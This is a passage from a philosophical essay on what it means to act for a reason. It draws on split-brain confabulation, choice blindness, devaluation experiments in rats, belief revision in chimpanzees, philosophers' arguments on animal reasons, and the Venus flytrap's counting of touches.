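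Stout's own objection to that theory is that it explains intentional action in terms of intentions, although he thinks we can attribute intentions only because we can already recognise intentional activity. He sides with Melden on this point, though he agrees with Davidson that reasons can be causes. Boris's misread bank statement is a problem for Stout. Returning the jacket was not objectively rational if Boris could afford it, yet Boris acted for a reason. Stout has to explain how a process that adapts to the facts can also produce an action based on a mistake, and it is tempting to do this by bringing the belief back in.

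### Doing something in order to do something else

Other philosophers, including George Wilson and Scott Sehon, explain actions by their goals. They hold that "in order to" describes what the agent was directing his behaviour at and cannot be translated into a statement about causes. The nephew may have poisoned the tea in order to end Charles's pain or in order to get the house. We can often tell which by asking what would have satisfied him. Suppose the dose leaves Charles alive but permanently unconscious and free of pain. That would satisfy a nephew who acted out of mercy, but not one who wanted the house, because he still needs Charles to die.

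This gives them an answer to Davidson, who had said that anyone who thinks reasons explain actions other than by causing them must say how. It also explains why the climber did not loosen his hold in order to be rid of the weight: he was not directing his hand at anything. This explanation does not require an account of the right kind of causal chain. The approach also does not require an agent to be able to speak, whereas Davidson came to deny that creatures without language have beliefs.

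A causal theorist will ask what makes it true that the nephew would have put the bottle away. It seems that he must already differ internally from a greedier man, and that this difference affects what his hands do. Teleologists can agree that actions have causes in the brain. They need only claim that we are not describing those causes when we say what someone was aiming at.

Teleologists treat goal-directedness as basic and leave it unexplained, while Davidson relied on a right way for reasons to cause actions that he could not spell out. His argument that the "because" is causal still seems to explain better how the nephew can have two reasons and act on only one. But calling a reason a cause does little to explain what the climber lacked. The accounts of guidance, sensitivity and goals come closer, because they all depend on how a movement would have changed if something relevant had been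 different.

In practice, people would probably begin by asking the nephew. He might say that he could not bear to see Charles suffer, and he might believe it. His sincerity does not settle the matter unless we know that the house played no part.

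## People who give reasons that did not move them

A sincere answer like the nephew's is usually impossible to check, because nobody else knows what moved him either. The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga worked with patients whose answers he could check, because he could give them a reason for doing something and keep that reason from the half of the brain that would have to explain the action.

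Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of the field of view and controls the opposite hand. Usually only the left half can produce speech.

In the best-known experiment, the left half of a patient's brain saw a picture of a chicken claw while the right half saw a snow scene. He then had to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand, controlled by the left half, pointed to a chicken. His left hand, controlled by the right half, pointed to a shovel. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when the experimenter asked why, the patient replied, "Oh, that's simple." In Gazzaniga's own retelling on a Planetary Society web page, the patient explained that the claw went with the chicken and that "you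 need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

The half of his brain that gave this answer could not have known why his left hand chose the shovel. Only the right half had seen the snow, and it could neither speak nor pass on what it had seen through the severed fibres. But Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* explains that both halves could see all the cards. The left half therefore knew that the hand was pointing to a shovel. It also knew about the claw, and its answer about the chicken shed connected the claw to the shovel.

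The two halves of a split brain are less completely separated than Gazzaniga's early work suggested. *Visual integration across fixation* notes that split-brain patients can say whether something has appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of view. The left half of the patient's brain may therefore have detected a second picture, but this doesn't mean he knew that it showed snow. If he had known, he would have had little reason to explain his choice by the shed.

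His explanation gave a good reason to match a shovel with a chicken claw, since people do clean chicken sheds with shovels. But that wasn't the reason his hand went to the shovel. He resembles Wittgenstein's painter, who points to the colour sample only afterwards, except that the painter might know he is doing this.

In another example, from Macmillan's *5.2 Our Divided Brain*, a patient's right hemisphere receives the order "Walk". He starts walking and, when asked why, says he is going into the house to get a Coke. This is harder to interpret, because once he has thought of a Coke he may want one. If he then goes to the fridge and turns back when he finds it empty, he was by that point walking to get a Coke, although that is not why he set off.

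Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that is always trying to explain our actions. He meant this to apply to everyone, but most people have not had the operation that separates the two halves. To support the claim about them, we need experiments on them.

### Identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described several such experiments. In one, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have affected them, nearly all denied it.

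These shoppers did not know what had influenced them, but they may still have given their real reasons. None of them thought that being on the right counted in favour of a pair of stockings, so position was a cause of their choice but not a reason for it. If a shopper said that the last pair felt softer, and it really did seem softer to her, perhaps because she came to it last, then its softness was her motivating reason, just as Desdemona's infidelity was Othello's. Both were mistaken about the facts, but not about what they acted on. But she may have picked the pair first and thought of the softness only when the interviewer asked, and we cannot tell from the experiment which happened.

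*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that people who cite the stockings experiment as evidence against introspection have confused a mental process with its psychological causes. Someone can be aware of deciding, and of what she is weighing, without being aware of everything that influenced the decision.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments avoids this difficulty better. Half the participants watched an interview with a college teacher who answered questions warmly, and the other half watched the same man answer coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films. Most people who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. People in the second group said that these features had made them like him less. They denied that disliking him had affected how they saw his features,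 although the comparison between the groups shows that it had. People do offer an accent as a reason for disliking someone, but here their irritation at the accent seems to have been an effect of the dislike.

The researchers thought that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, much as an outsider would. If a plausible cause happens to be the real one, the answer is correct. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also admitted that some shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that an influence people overlooked was often only one of several, so the cause people mentioned may have been more important.

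In one experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10 to 20 per cent. Asked why they had said "Tide", students hardly ever mentioned the pairs. They said that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. But if the cues only doubled the rate, about half of the cued students who gave a target word would have given it anyway, and a student whose mother used Tide may well have been right about why she thought of it.

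### Faces that people had not chosen

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*) complained that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered their own experiments on "choice blindness" as a continuation. In the first, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs. He hid a copy of the rejected face behind the chosen one, slid the copy across the table, and covered the chosen photograph with his sleeve. The participant picked up the photograph of the face she had rejected and explained why she had chosen it.

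Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. They noticed more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Participants explained these choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the choices they had really made. Some of their reasons could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as liking dark hair after having picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said "because she smiled". This was false of that photograph, but it may well have been the real reason for the original choice.

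Later experiments have found choice blindness in other areas, including decisions about investments and pensions (*choice blindness in financial decision making*). Detection rates vary considerably. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants detected 40.5 per cent of the changes. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out only about 10 per cent of the changes at the time, but when researchers asked afterwards, over half of them turned out to have noticed.

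That gap suggests that some participants see the swap and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation for his results. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the possibility more thoroughly with a computer version of the task. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and swapped the chosen one in eight trials each. Participants pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps as they happened. When later told of the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, they identified about 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they did not mention, as pupils do when people are surprised.

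Ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. If so, they were playing along rather than confabulating, since they did not believe what they said.

The researchers call their evidence of silent detection "conclusive", but it is much stronger for colour photographs than for faces. When they repeated the experiment with black-and-white faces, 23 participants could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, and they made more false alarms. Their pupils had widened at these swaps too, which may mean that they noticed them and then forgot, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Their brains may instead have registered a mismatch without their ever being aware of it, though Grassi and colleagues think this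 unlikely. They also accept that people may have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter is sitting across the table with a pack of cards. The 2005 experiment probably overestimated how many people missed the swaps, but it is hard to believe that everyone who praised the wrong face was pretending.

### Whether people generally invent their reasons

People's explanations of their real and swapped choices were very alike, but this need not mean that people generally invent their reasons after the event. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, on which the similarity suggests that confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs a special argument. But a witness who correctly remembers a red car may give a statement just as confident and detailed as that of a witness who misremembers a blue car as red, and we would not conclude from this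 that the first witness made hers up.

A weaker conclusion is that someone's sincerity does not show that the reason she gives was operative, meaning that it actually moved her. One clear case, such as the man with the shovel, is enough to establish this. The strong conclusion is about how often people are wrong, and studies designed to catch people in error are poorly suited to measuring that. For example, shoppers choosing between identical stockings were bound to be wrong if they said that one pair was better made.

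In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to make 100 choices between two rental homes with real differences. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, which varied from trial to trial. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much weight the person had given to each feature, then asked the person how much each had mattered. On average, the correlation between the calculated and reported weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. A group of decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. For choices between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

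Around half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly when the researchers left these people out. Nisbett and Wilson could still reply that people had worked out their weights as an outsider would. So Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants apparently knew something about their choices that the observers could not tell from the choices alone. This might have been general knowledge of their own tastes rather than awareness of what they were doing at the time, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

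These results contradict the strong conclusion, at least for choices of this kind. They do not show that people are usually right about their reasons in everyday life, where they have no table of the things that might matter. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and even then some did worse than chance. The questionnaire also could not reveal an influence like the stockings' position, because it asked only about the nine features.

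To reconcile these findings with choice blindness, *People confabulate with high confidence* proposes that people confabulate when little inside them supported the decision, and otherwise have reasonable access to what drove it. This would explain why researchers find so many people confabulating about unfamiliar faces and trivial purchases. The nephew may still be unreliable, even though his choice was momentous. He had plenty of reason to poison Charles, but he also has a strong motive, which people choosing stockings lack, not to see himself as a man who kills for a house.

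### Changing the reason and watching what happens

In each of these studies, the researchers could compare people's explanations with what had happened because they controlled the supposed reason themselves. Morris and colleagues had to vary the homes and see how the choices changed before they could say that people were often right. Just asking people what mattered to them would have shown only what they believed about themselves.

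The same method would show why the patient pointed to the shovel, even to someone who had never heard of the corpus callosum. If we keep the snow scene but replace the chicken claw with a fish, and the left hand still points to the shovel, then the chicken shed had nothing to do with it, whatever explanation the patient now gives about fish. If we then bring back the claw and replace the snow with a beach, and the hand moves to a bucket, then it had pointed to the shovel because of the snow. To find out whether someone acts on a reason, we have to change that reason, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the behaviour changes.

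The test works only if the agent knows about the change. If the uncle secretly leaves the house to a cousin, the nephew will poison the tea just as before, whether or not he is doing it for the house. Even if someone tells him about the new will, he may go ahead out of pity, although greed had been moving him until he heard the news. The test can also be repeated only if the choice can be, so it is better suited to choosing a home to rent than to a poisoning.

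Moving the stockings around would show that position affects which pair people choose, but position would still be only a cause. To act on a reason, a person must respond to what the change means for something she wants or is trying to do. Asking her why she chose can help researchers guess what to vary, and she may well be right. But the test does not depend on her answer, so researchers can also use it on animals that cannot give one.

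## A rat whose food was spoiled and a chimpanzee that weighs evidence

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a pellet of food. It may be pressing to get the pellet, or it may be pressing out of habit whenever a lever is in front of it, as people flick a light switch even when they know the bulb has gone. The behaviour looks the same in either case. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to tell the difference by putting the rat off the pellets and seeing whether it went on pressing.

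### Spoiling the food

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the procedure. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free, whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away, let each rat eat one of the two kinds, and made it ill afterwards, until it refused to eat that kind at all. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one. Finally, they put the lever back and counted each rat's presses, without giving any food.

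The rats that had come to dislike the pellet they had worked for pressed the lever less than the rats that had come to dislike the free one. Illness alone cannot explain this, because all the rats had been ill. They had not learned to associate the lever with nausea either, because the lever was absent when they were ill. They also could not learn during the test that pressing produced a pellet they now disliked, because no pellets arrived.

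A rat that pressed less must have combined two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produced this pellet and that this pellet was no longer worth having. If it had still wanted the pellet, it would have had no reason to slow down. If it had loathed the pellet but never learned that pressing produced it, the loathing would not have changed how much it pressed. The same kind of test would show why the split-brain patient pointed to the shovel.

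Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which thirsty rats worked for sugar solution and then received one injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats worked less in the later test only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime. They seem to have discovered that they disliked the sugar by tasting it, rather than working this out from their illness, as someone may only discover that she has gone off coffee when she takes a sip.

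The American psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result. Without tasting the spoiled food again, his rats cut back on whichever action had earned it. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how close an action came to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar solution. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats had the injection straight after the session with sugar, and the other eight six hours later, too late to spoil the sugar.

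Before the injection, the two groups had performed the first action at similar average rates, 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute, and the second at 6.9 and 6.5. In a half-hour test the next day, with no sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the second action much less than the other group, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again.

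Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. An action close to the food is subject to the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs, in which things that go with food become attractive and can lose their attraction when the food does. A rat could give up such an action without knowing what the action achieves. Giving up an action further from the food is therefore better evidence that a rat acts on what it knows and wants.

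### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams found that the result depended on how much practice the rats had. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets hadn't been spoiled. Psychologists call such pressing a habit, because the lever triggers it whatever the outcome. The pellets still help to explain why the rat presses, since it would never have acquired the habit without them, but they are no longer its motivating reason, if they ever were.

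Practice is not the only thing that matters. Perez and Dickinson point out that several earlier attempts to show an effect of spoiling the food had failed, and that all of them had rewarded the rats on an interval schedule. On such a schedule, a pellet becomes available after a certain time on average, and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. If a rat presses *B* times a minute and each press has a chance *n* of paying off, the number of pellets it earns per minute is

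*Y* = *nB*.

So a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. For an interval schedule, a widely accepted formula is

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*),

where *t* is the average interval and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. If *t* is one minute and *a* is 1, a rat that presses 10 times a minute earns about 0.91 pellets a minute, and one that presses 20 times earns about 0.95. It gets almost nothing for the extra work.

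In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules, matching either the chance that a press would produce food or the rate at which the rats received it. In both cases, spoiling the food reduced pressing in the rats trained on a ratio schedule but not in those trained on an interval schedule. Dickinson proposed that a rat learns what pressing does by experiencing more food when it presses more and less food when it presses less. It hardly experiences this on an interval schedule, or after long training, when it presses at a steady, high rate and no longer finds out what happens when it slows down.

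This explanation accounts for the effects of both practice and schedule, but it may be wrong. Garr, Bushra and colleagues trained rats on interval schedules and varied how closely the rate of reward followed the rate of responding. When they devalued the reward, the rats behaved in a goal-directed way regardless of how closely the two rates had been correlated.

Long practice has been surprisingly bad at producing habits in people in the laboratory. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which people spent three days pressing a key that made a reward more likely. When the researchers then made pressing reduce the chance of a reward, the participants cut back just as much as people who had practised less. *The evaluation of devaluation* notes that one study found more habitual responding after long training, but several attempts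 to repeat the finding failed. It suggests that many apparent habits in such studies come from a failure to spoil the reward properly. Researchers cannot force a volunteer to eat a snack until she is sick of it, so if she keeps pressing for it, she may still want some.

If a rat presses a lever less after its food has been spoiled, this is hard to explain unless the rat knew what pressing produced. A rat that keeps pressing may do so out of habit, but it may also still like the food, or it may not yet have tasted the food again and found that it no longer likes it. Anyone who calls the pressing a habit has to rule out these other two explanations.

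### Two criteria for belief and desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed a standard for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises it as two criteria. There must be evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it in some sense wants the outcome (the desire criterion). These correspond closely to the belief and pro attitude in Davidson's account of a reason, but Heyes and Dickinson added that experimenters should manipulate each. They can change the desire by spoiling the food, and the belief by changing what the behaviour brings about.

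Some behaviour meets one criterion and fails the other. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, gives the example of a rat that approaches the place where food usually appears. If experimenters make the rat dislike the food, it approaches less often, which suggests that a desire for the food affects its behaviour. But if they withhold the food whenever the rat approaches, it keeps approaching. It seems to have no belief about what approaching achieves, or at least none that affects what it does.

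The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that such an animal might have a perfectly good belief. Chicks in an experiment with a food bowl still got the food about 30 per cent of the time, perhaps often enough for them to go on believing that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with a record of one pigeon over 40 trials. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, so it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. For a while it pecked on every trial and got nothing, then it gradually stopped. Once it stopped, the food came back, and the pigeon started pecking and lost the food again. The record contains two complete cycles of this.

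The pigeon resumed pecking after getting food by *not* pecking. An association between the signal and food explains this easily, because the association weakens when the food stops and recovers when the food returns. A belief that pecking produces food would not explain it. Allen and Bekoff's explanation might have worked if the pigeon had gone on pecking because pecking sometimes got it food.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's mind, since we can always blame some background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave an example in which their own method could mislead. Hungry rats that are made thirsty will work harder for sugar water only if they have previously had both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who had not given them that experience could find that they worked no harder and wrongly conclude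 that they had not been working for the sugar water on purpose. Heyes and Dickinson still thought the greater danger was never giving up a belief-and-desire explanation. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings so well that even mindless behaviour there tends to look sensible, so researchers have to arrange unusual circumstances to find out more.

*GOALIATH* suggests that definitions of this kind bring in more theory than they need. One could accept the results about the rats and say only that they adjust their pressing to its outcome, without calling anything in them a belief. But something in the rat still has to record what pressing produces, and something else has to record what the pellet is now worth, because the experimenters changed only the pellet's value.

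### The wasp at its burrow

Philosophers' standard example of an animal that only seems to have reasons is the digger wasp. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she does this every time someone moves the cricket, instead of taking it straight in.

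Fred Keijzer, in *The Sphex story* (2013), traced the anecdote through decades of retelling and found it had become much neater than the observations behind it. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that repeated her inspection some forty times, but he also described wasps from another colony that gave up the inspection after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket straight in. Philosophers and cognitive scientists kept repeating the first observation and left out the second.

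The wasps that changed their routine may not have done so for a reason, since an animal can stop responding to something merely because it has happened several times in a row. The wasp that kept inspecting is not obviously stupid either, because something could have crawled into the burrow since she last looked. We would need to know whether she inspects *in order to* keep her young safe, and moving the cricket does not test this. The rat experiment is more informative because Adams and Dickinson changed what the rats' behaviour was worth to them, not just whether somebody interrupted it.

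### Changing a chimpanzee's mind

The rat experiment changes what an animal wants, while *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that changed what chimpanzees had reason to believe. The researchers hid a reward and gave the chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where it was. Twenty chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda took part in five experiments, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds Chimpanzees Revise Beliefs When Stronger Evidence Emerges*.

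404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human like rational thought breakthrough study finds* describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee got a clue that pointed to one box, made a choice, then got a clue that pointed to another and could choose again. One clue was weak, the sound of a box being shaken, and the other was strong, a direct view of the food. The chimpanzees usually switched when the strong clue came second and usually kept to their original choice when it came first. Particle.news reports that they followed the better evidence in about 80 per cent of trials, and that about 18 of the 20 chimpanzees showed this pattern.

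Testing both orders rules out some very simple strategies. A chimpanzee that always chose the box with the latest clue would have switched both times, and one that always stuck to its first choice would never have switched. Schleihauf and colleagues report that the choices fitted a formal model of rational belief revision. But a chimpanzee might do as well by going to whichever box had the more exciting clue. Seeing food could attract it more than hearing a rattle, even if it didn't compare the two as evidence.

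The last experiment makes this explanation less likely. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes how chimpanzees heard something bouncing around in one box, which they would have taken for an apple. The experimenter then took a stone out of that box. The chimpanzees immediately chose the other box, although it had seemed less promising before. They had learned that their evidence for the first box was weaker than it had seemed, but had been given no better evidence about the second.

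To test whether a chimpanzee simply avoids boxes with stones in them, we could let it see an apple in a box and then take a stone out of the same box. The stone could account for a rattle, but it is no reason to doubt that the apple is there. A chimpanzee that understood this would stay with the box, while one that disliked stones would leave. If the stone puts the chimpanzee off only when its sole evidence of food was a noise, we can hardly explain its choice without supposing that it connects the stone with the noise.

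Schleihauf thinks the experiment shows more than this. She told ScienceAlert that being reflectively responsive to reasons means that "you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and that the chimpanzees' change of mind is evidence of this ability. Her colleague Jan Engelmann contrasts it with an amoeba unreflectively following chemical signals to food. Many responses fall between these two. A man who hears a bang and takes it for a gunshot will calm down when he sees an old car backfiring. He has responded to the discovery that his evidence was misleading, but he need not have thought about that evidence or why he believed it was a gunshot. The chimpanzees, too, might have changed their minds about the apple without thinking about their own beliefs.

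### Arguments that reasons require language

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports that Hume thought it obvious that animals have thought and reason. He could think so partly because he set a low standard for both. He took a belief to be a lively idea called up by past experience, and reason to be a kind of instinct, so even the pigeon might qualify.

Davidson asked for much more. In his example, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat went up the maple next to it. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden, it is hard to say whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. It is also hard to see how a dog could think of something as a tree without many other beliefs about trees. This leaves us unsure what the dog believes, but it does not show that the dog believes nothing,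 since toddlers have beliefs about trees even though their idea of a tree is patchy too.

Davidson's main argument was that having a belief requires having the concept of a belief. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find none. On Davidson's view, being surprised involves realising that his belief was false, so he must have the idea that a belief can be true or false. Davidson thought that only a creature that interprets what others say could have that idea. If he was right, the rat has no beliefs and so cannot act for a reason even on the modest reading, which requires only that beliefs and wants guide what an agent does.

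The chimpanzees heard a rattle, saw a stone and changed their minds. Davidson could accept every result and still deny that they had the *idea* of having been mistaken. But the experiment casts some doubt on an earlier step in his argument, because if a chimpanzee can give up a mistaken expectation when it discovers what misled it, it is less clear why having beliefs should require being able to think about beliefs.

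The South African philosopher John McDowell also thinks that a creature needs concepts to have reasons of the kind we have, and that humans acquire these concepts as they learn a language. A deer that runs from a wolf responds to danger, which is a good reason to run, but it cannot consider whether the danger gives it enough reason to run. McDowell can therefore admit that animals respond intelligently to things that are in fact reasons, while denying that they respond to them *as* reasons. Spoiling a rat's food has no bearing on this denial, because it shows only that the rat responds to something that is in fact a reason.

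The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks the ability to step back from a motive is what matters. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person who notices that she wants to do something can ask whether this is a reason to do it, and need not act until she has an answer. Korsgaard thinks other animals have desires but cannot step back from them. The rat that stops pressing is no counterexample, because it has lost its desire for the pellet rather than stepped back from it. Even the chimpanzees reconsidered only where the food was, not whether to go after it.

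### Reasons without general concepts

The German philosopher Hans-Johann Glock, in *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009), argues that animals can, using a view of reasons like Dancy's. If reasons are usually facts about the world, an animal need not think about its own mind to act on them. A dog can run to the door because its owner is coming home. It has to be aware that she is coming and want to greet her, but it does not have to judge that her coming is a reason to run. The devaluation experiment is directly relevant on this view because it tests whether a rat's pressing depends on a fact about what pressing brings. Glock's opponents can still ask what makes that fact the rat's own reason, and not just something the rat is built to track.

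Hurley argues that to have reasons of its own, an agent must be able to combine its perceptions and intentions flexibly, so that the same end can lead to different actions in different circumstances. It must also be able to make a mistake by its own standards and try again by other means. On her account, a creature that meets these conditions has reasons, even if only in certain situations. Hurley calls these "islands of practical rationality". She contrasts them with full conceptual ability, which would let a creature use any element of a thought in other thoughts on other subjects.

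One of her examples comes from Sarah Boysen's work, in which a chimpanzee had to point to one of two dishes of sweets, and the dish it pointed to went to another chimpanzee. To get more sweets, it should have pointed to the smaller amount, but it kept pointing to the larger. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that the chimpanzee had learned, it pointed to the smaller number. It seems to have had a reason to choose the smaller amount, and to have been able to act on that reason with numerals but not with sweets in front of it. Korsgaard could use this example too, because the chimpanzee could not get any distance from wanting the sweets when it saw them, and the numerals may have helped only by weakening the temptation.

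Hurley's conditions do not solve the problem of deviant causes. She accepts that a reason must cause an action in the right way, but points out that this is just as true of agents with concepts. Davidson's climber had all the concepts he needed. So the lack of a general account of what counts as the right way is no special argument against animals acting for reasons.

### Two kinds of purposive action

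Hurley and McDowell may disagree less than they seem to, because they have different requirements for a reason. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill argues that human action can fit either account. Someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave may start running at once. She may be running because she could reach the bus before it goes, or because the driver might see her and wait. Butterfill thinks there can be a particular reason why she runs even if she is aware of neither consideration. Her running is purposive, but it occurs because it is reasonable, not because she finds it so. In other cases, people act partly because they are aware of a reason as a reason. He thinks infants, dogs and rats act only in the first way.

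This seems right about the rat, which shows every sign of pressing to get the pellet but no sign of asking itself whether the pellet is worth the effort. It is less clearly right about chimpanzees if Schleihauf's interpretation of the stone experiment is correct. But that experiment concerns evidence for a belief, and a chimpanzee that could judge its evidence might still never ask whether it ought to take the food. Hurley warns against treating reasons for acting as reasons for believing something about what to do.

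Butterfill also gives a reason to doubt that behaviour alone will settle the matter. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. They might cheer her up because she likes lilies, or because she likes being given flowers of any kind. On one theory, Ashwin's beliefs determine which of these is his reason. On the other, which Butterfill attributes to Stout and the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, his reason depends on the conditions under which buying lilies is suited to cheering her up, or has succeeded in the past. Butterfill shows that the two theories could agree in every situation about which consideration explains what Ashwin did, and disagree only about why it does. Researchers could therefore vary what Sarah likes, and what Ashwin has heard about it, and never find a case where the theories' predictions differ.

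He concludes that both theories are true, but of different actions, and that the second fits actions that people and animals perform without reflection. The second theory refers to functions and to what a mechanism is suited to do, so it is not obvious that it applies only to creatures with minds.

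## A flytrap that counts touches and a thermostat

Plants have many mechanisms suited to doing something, and most biologists think that plants have no minds. The Venus flytrap is a good test case because it behaves as if it were judging whether a catch is worth digesting. It grows in poor soil and gets some of its nutrients from insects, but making digestive enzymes takes a lot of resources. In *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials*, Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues (2016) studied what has to happen before the plant makes these enzymes.

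Each leaf ends in a trap with two lobes, and each lobe has about three trigger hairs on the inside. An insect that bends a hair sets off an action potential, an electrical signal like those in animal nerves, which spreads across the whole trap. The trap stays open after one signal, but if another follows soon enough, the lobes snap shut in a fraction of a second. Böhm and colleagues give the time limit as 15 to 20 seconds in their introduction and about 30 seconds in their discussion. Closing depends on the number of signals rather than touches, and *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* reports that one touch can be enough if it sets off two signals.

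The trapped insect struggles and keeps bending the hairs. Crickets set off an average of 63 signals in their first hour inside. To find out what these signals do, the researchers waited until the trap had closed, then bent the hairs themselves once a minute. They measured the activity of various genes four hours after the first touch. The table combines their results with an earlier finding about calcium.

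| Signals | What happens in the trap |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays open, but another signal will now close it |
| 2 | It closes, and a gene involved in detecting a touch hormone becomes more active |
| 3 | Calcium rises in the glands that line the trap |
| About 5 | Genes for digestive enzymes, and for a channel that takes up sodium from the prey, become clearly more active |
| 5 to 60 | The sodium-channel gene becomes up to 60 times as active |

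If the trap receives only the two signals that close it, it opens again, so the plant wastes no enzymes on a falling twig. The hormone jasmonic acid links touch to digestion. When the researchers sprayed an active form of it onto open traps, the traps slowly closed and began to secrete fluid, although nobody had touched the hairs. When they blocked the hormone, even 60 signals did not start digestion.

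The article's summary calls this counting and compares the plant with children, who can count at 15 to 18 months. But a child who can count can also count other things, such as spoons. The trap only needs something inside it to build up to certain levels, as water builds up in a bath until the tenth bucket makes it overflow.

### What the first touch leaves behind

After the first touch, the trap looks the same, but something in it has changed, because a second touch will close it if it comes ten seconds later but not if it comes ten minutes later. Böhm and colleagues write that the plant has "memorized" the first signal. According to *Biological computation*, each touch adds to an electrical charge, and the trap closes when the charge reaches a threshold, which is higher in larger traps. *Abundance of Cysteine Endopeptidase Dionain in Digestive Fluid of Venus Flytrap* mentions that repeated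 weak voltages can also close a trap, which again suggests that it stores charge.

An electrode can detect the first signal, but a bystander sees only an open trap. The plant undergoes an inner change that is a normal step towards movement, with no observable change in its behaviour. We might describe a paralysed person's attempt to raise her arm in the same words. But we need not say that the flytrap has willed anything, so a hidden inner change is not enough for an act of will, even if it usually leads to movement.

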